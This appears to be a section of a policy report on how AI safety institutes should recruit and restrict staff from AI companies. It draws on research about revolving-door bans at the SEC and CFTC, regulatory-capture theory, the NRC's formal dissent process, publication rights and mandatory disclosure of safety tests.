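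### Restrictions on the next job

US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. An official counts as senior if their basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this threshold to find out how much officials value the option of a job in industry. Someone on $171,000 who accepts a promotion to $178,000 becomes subject to the ban. If they hope to represent companies before the agency soon after leaving, they may prefer to turn it down.

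In payroll records from 2004 to 2021, salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the CFTC. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of regulators in the affected agencies respond to the restriction, and that they give up about $6,400 a year to avoid it. The exact share is uncertain, since an earlier draft, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put it at 32 percent in 13 agencies. But the pattern is convincing, because SEC salaries clustered only after the agency's exemption ended in 2013. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff also kept their pay below a threshold after a 2007 law introduced one.

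After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now faced the ban, became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of an industry job had made them lenient. This doesn't necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding that lawyers bound for specialist firms were tougher. Their data left out dropped investigations and so would not capture leniency of that kind, which would show up as fewer enforcement actions.

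A longer ban would probably achieve little. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the ban to two years reduces leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it increases leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. This also hurts the agency, because the officials who do so had been earning more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, and they turn down senior jobs where the agency could have used them.

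An AI safety institute should therefore base any restriction on what a person worked on. It should also focus less on lobbying than US law does. That law bars former officials from contacting their old agency but lets them advise an employer behind the scenes. A former tester could do the most damage through such advice, by explaining how the institute's unpublished tests work so that the company could train its next model to pass them. The institute could require departing staff to keep the tests secret, and replace the most sensitive tests when somebody leaves. Nobody has measured how well this would work.

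De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, propose a more selective ban. In their model, a company earns G from a new product, which causes damage D if it is unsafe. Let G be 10 and D be 30, and suppose one product in five is unsafe. Without more information, the government should approve the product, because the expected damage is only

0.2 × 30 = 6.

But if an expert finds evidence of danger and hides it, the company gains 10 and the public loses 30. Although the company can't sign a contract for such a favour, it can openly hire lenient experts year after year, until new experts learn to expect a job in return for leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz would ban experts from joining the company only if they had reported no evidence against it. An expert who hid evidence could then not take the job meant as a reward.

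In theory, this works best when a company and an agency deal with each other often, as AI companies and institutes do. But the British institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so nearly all its testers would meet the condition. A tester could also report several minor flaws and leave out a serious one. The idea suits a yes-or-no approval better than a long test report.

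### Restrictions that follow recruits from their last job

Toynbee says cooling-off periods usually last one or two years and mainly cover direct ties. That looks too short, because SEC reviewers' favour towards their old firms' clients only begins to fade after three to five years. Kubic told the McCombs School of Business that the American Accounting Association restricts people from reviewing work from a former institution for five years, and suggested that the SEC's precautions should last longer than one year. Toynbee cautioned that a fixed cutoff might be hard to apply with limited staff.

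Whether an AI safety institute could bar testers from judging their former employers' models depends on where the testers come from. Suppose it has 20 testers, five from each of four companies. Under this rule, 15 could still judge each company's models. But if 14 of the 20 came from one company, only six could judge that company's models.

The other 14 could still explain how the company trains its models and where its engineers tend to cut corners, then let colleagues decide what the test results mean. This would probably reduce the bias but might not remove it, because colleagues could pick up a former employee's trust in the company along with the facts.

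### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants, gives its experts two formal ways to object. They can refuse to concur with a draft, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Under the rules in force before 2026, NRC contractors could file these opinions too.

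The process has changed some decisions. NRC (2002) describes a review of 47 cases from the previous eight years by a panel of managers and a union representative. The panel recommended awards for two people whose objections had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for five others. Six more had already received enough recognition, so the number of improved decisions may be higher. NRC (2014) reports a survey of people who had filed opinions since 2004 and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision.

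People who refused to concur with drafts reported much worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75 percent of those who answered an internal survey said they received poor performance reviews afterwards. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The sample was probably small because few people file objections, but the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

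Larger surveys also found fear of reprisals. In 2015, 64 percent of NRC employees said people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear, and 20 percent had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes the internal study that produced these figures. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, but the figures are the agency's own. The study also counted five reports of possible reprisals in three years, which is worrying at an agency where ten people or fewer use the formal process in a typical year.

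Fear matters because, as Harrison (2018) explains in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a good objection can fail either because the expert never raises it or because the agency gives the wrong answer. If half of the experts with a good objection file it, and the agency responds correctly to half of those, it benefits from only a quarter of the good objections. Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the process. Experts who had filed objections mostly doubted that it worked, while the managers who decided on them mostly thought it took too much time.

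The NRC has recently done more for the managers. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that disputes over drafts used to take 59 business days, and that the agency often missed its 135-day target for differing opinions. The new targets are 11 to 15 days for disputes over drafts and 11 to 21 days for differing opinions. The NRC now ranks each objection by its importance for safety and frees the reviewers from other work. In two trials the process took an average of 7.5 days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says the reviews will be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to show that. The NRC could also rank an objection too low when only one expert sees the danger, and those cases matter most.

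Former NRC officials still value the process. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a workshop where one said that many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed. Others complained that objections dragged on because managers lacked the technical knowledge to settle them.

A written objection can be useful even if managers reject it. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every formal dissent related to its current rewrite of 47 regulations, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Without a formal dissent process, they would have had to rely on whistleblowers.

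An AI safety institute would need a faster process than the NRC's, whose old target was 135 business days. That is more than six months, by which time a company may have replaced the model. Instead of delaying a report, the institute could attach the objection to it, so that the company and the minister see both. At a small institute everyone would guess who wrote the objection, so protection from reprisals would matter more than anonymity. The process can only help with dangers that somebody at the institute has noticed. It would not have revealed the problem with MCAS to the FAA, because the people with doubts worked for Boeing.

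### A right to publish

A dissent process mostly helps experts reach their own managers. A right to publish would help when those managers, or the politicians above them, withhold the findings. The CFTC's economists had no such right, and the agency held up finished papers for more than a year.

The NRC offers a limited precedent. It publishes summaries of its decisions on differing opinions, and releases the key records if the person who filed the opinion asks. Harrison reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. But the NRC has been less open about its own failings. When Lochbaum requested the study of reprisals, the agency blacked out a page of survey results to protect employees' anonymity. The full page, which Lochbaum later obtained from a confidential source, named nobody.

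A right to publish is therefore weak unless the rules limit what a reviewer may remove. A sensible rule would require an AI safety institute to publish a short summary of every test by a fixed date. A reviewer could remove trade secrets and instructions for an attack, but not the conclusion. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the institute would publish anyway.

The main objection is that companies might stop submitting models if the results could embarrass them, which is a serious problem for an institute that depends on their goodwill. The institute should at least agree the rule with each company before testing starts, since a company that has just seen a bad result will be much harder to persuade. Unless the rule were in a statute, a government could still abolish it, as the Trump administration did with the American centre's public reports.

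### Power to demand information

Legal power to demand information would reduce an institute's dependence on goodwill, but it is of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for, as happened at the FAA with MCAS. Congress partly solved this problem in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose certain flight-control systems without being asked.

AI companies could similarly be required to give an institute a list of every safety test they ran on a model, including any they abandoned. If the list has 40 tests and the company supplies results for 37, the institute would know to ask about the other three. Officials could then learn something from a company's silence, which the FAA could not do when Boeing said nothing about its simulator test. Requiring a list would also be much less intrusive than the CFTC's failed demand for trading firms' source code.

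Companies could respond by not running tests whose results they might regret, so the institute would also need to know which tests a careful developer would run. Legal demands might also make companies less open. If every conversation went through lawyers, companies might cooperate less readily than OpenAI did when it quickly fixed the flaws that the American centre found. The EU's AI Office has not had its enforcement powers long enough to show whether they do more good than harm.

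### Specialists who leave and colleagues who stay

New scientific and technical staff at the FDA take one to three years to become fully effective, according to a 2012 estimate that GAO cites. At that rate, a specialist on a two-year contract would be fully effective for at most one year. The former NRC officials described a similar problem with managers. Offices spent a lot of time training senior executives who soon moved on, and some new executives sent what one participant called "no brainer issues" to higher management because they didn't know they could settle them.

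Pairing specialists with permanent staff should reduce these losses. The FDA's software laboratory, where permanent engineers worked alongside visiting academics, had a clearer effect on policy than the CFTC's visiting economists did. This is weak evidence for pairing, because the two programmes differed in many other ways.

A specialist who has tested models at a company can probably start testing them for a government within weeks. They need to learn which findings a minister can use and what the institute told the company last time, and a permanent colleague can tell them. The colleague should record the model version, the prompts, the settings and any suspicion that the specialist couldn't prove. The institute can check whether this record is good enough by having the colleague repeat the test a month later without the specialist's help.

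Permanent staff would need regular technical training, or they would gradually become administrators. Lutz and Cole heard that NRC staff without deep expertise in a subject relied on prescriptive guidance instead. In AI safety, guidance written last year may describe tests that today's models pass easily.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Most evidence about expertise in government comes from agencies that make binding decisions about technologies that change over years. AI safety institutes differ from them in at least four ways:

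| How most institutes differ | Older findings this weakens | Older findings this strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| They write no rules | Experienced officials and strong staffs finish more rules; former executives write more complex ones | Reviewers favour past and future employers |
| They need companies' permission to test | Tough officials build good careers | Agencies that depend on industry for facts hear mostly from industry |
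| They recruit from a few companies | Cooling-off periods cost little in recruitment | Ties to a former employer make reviewers miss errors |
| Their knowledge ages in months | Long service on one subject is valuable | Recent outside experience is valuable; slow procedures lose information |

Testing a model is closer to reviewing a patent application or a set of accounts than to writing a rule, so the studies of patent examiners and SEC accountants are probably the best guides. Unlike patent examiners, though, testers at most institutes can't approve or block anything, so a favour from them is worth less. It could still help a company that wants to tell customers or ministers that a government found no serious problems.

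The EU's AI Office is the main exception. It is a regulator itself, so most of the older findings apply to it with little adjustment.

Because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, the bias of industry hires could also outlast their expertise. An auditor who joins the SEC still knows useful things about auditing five years later. Someone who left an AI company two years ago may know little about how it trains models today, but if they resemble the SEC's accountants, they will still be inclined to trust the company's work.

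### The case for hiring freely from AI companies

An institute without people who have built advanced models may not know what to test or when to doubt a company's answer, and legal powers can't make up for that. Academics and career officials can learn a lot from published research, but companies don't publish everything they know.

The evidence of bias also mostly supports restricting assignments rather than hiring. If a former auditor is a poor judge of an old firm's clients, the SEC can still hire the auditor and give those clients to someone else. In the best evidence on agency heads, Duchin and Wang found that stricter enforcement and more active rulemaking made them more likely to move later to better-run firms, as measured by sales per employee. If AI companies also respect tough testers, people who hope to return to industry have a reason to find serious flaws.

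Restrictions fall on people who are already giving up a great deal of money. A longer ban is estimated to have a tiny effect on recruitment across the US government, but most federal employees do not have offers from several AI companies. The effect could be much larger among people who do, and losing five of them would matter to an institute that wants only 20.

### The case for limits

There is a case for limits even if nobody is corrupt. People who learned to test models at the same company may share its assumptions about which dangers are realistic and which tests are good enough. If they make up most of an institute, there may be nobody to notice what they all overlook. Toynbee suspects the SEC reviewers' bias was unconscious, in which case asking people to declare their interests wouldn't remove it.

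An institute also has fewer ways to correct a mistake. The public can comment on a proposed US rule, and a court sometimes reviews it. A test report may go only to the company and a few officials, so the model's users could be the first to find a problem the testers missed. Institutes also deal repeatedly with the same few companies, and De Chiara and Schwarz expect an unspoken promise of future jobs to be most credible in that situation.

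On balance, the evidence favours limiting what recruits may judge over limiting whom an institute may hire. But this works only if enough testers come from outside the company whose models are being judged. If the institute capped the share from any one company at about a third, at least two thirds of its testers would be free to judge that company's models. The number is a guess, and a new institute might have to exceed it for a year or two, because the first good recruits often bring their former colleagues.
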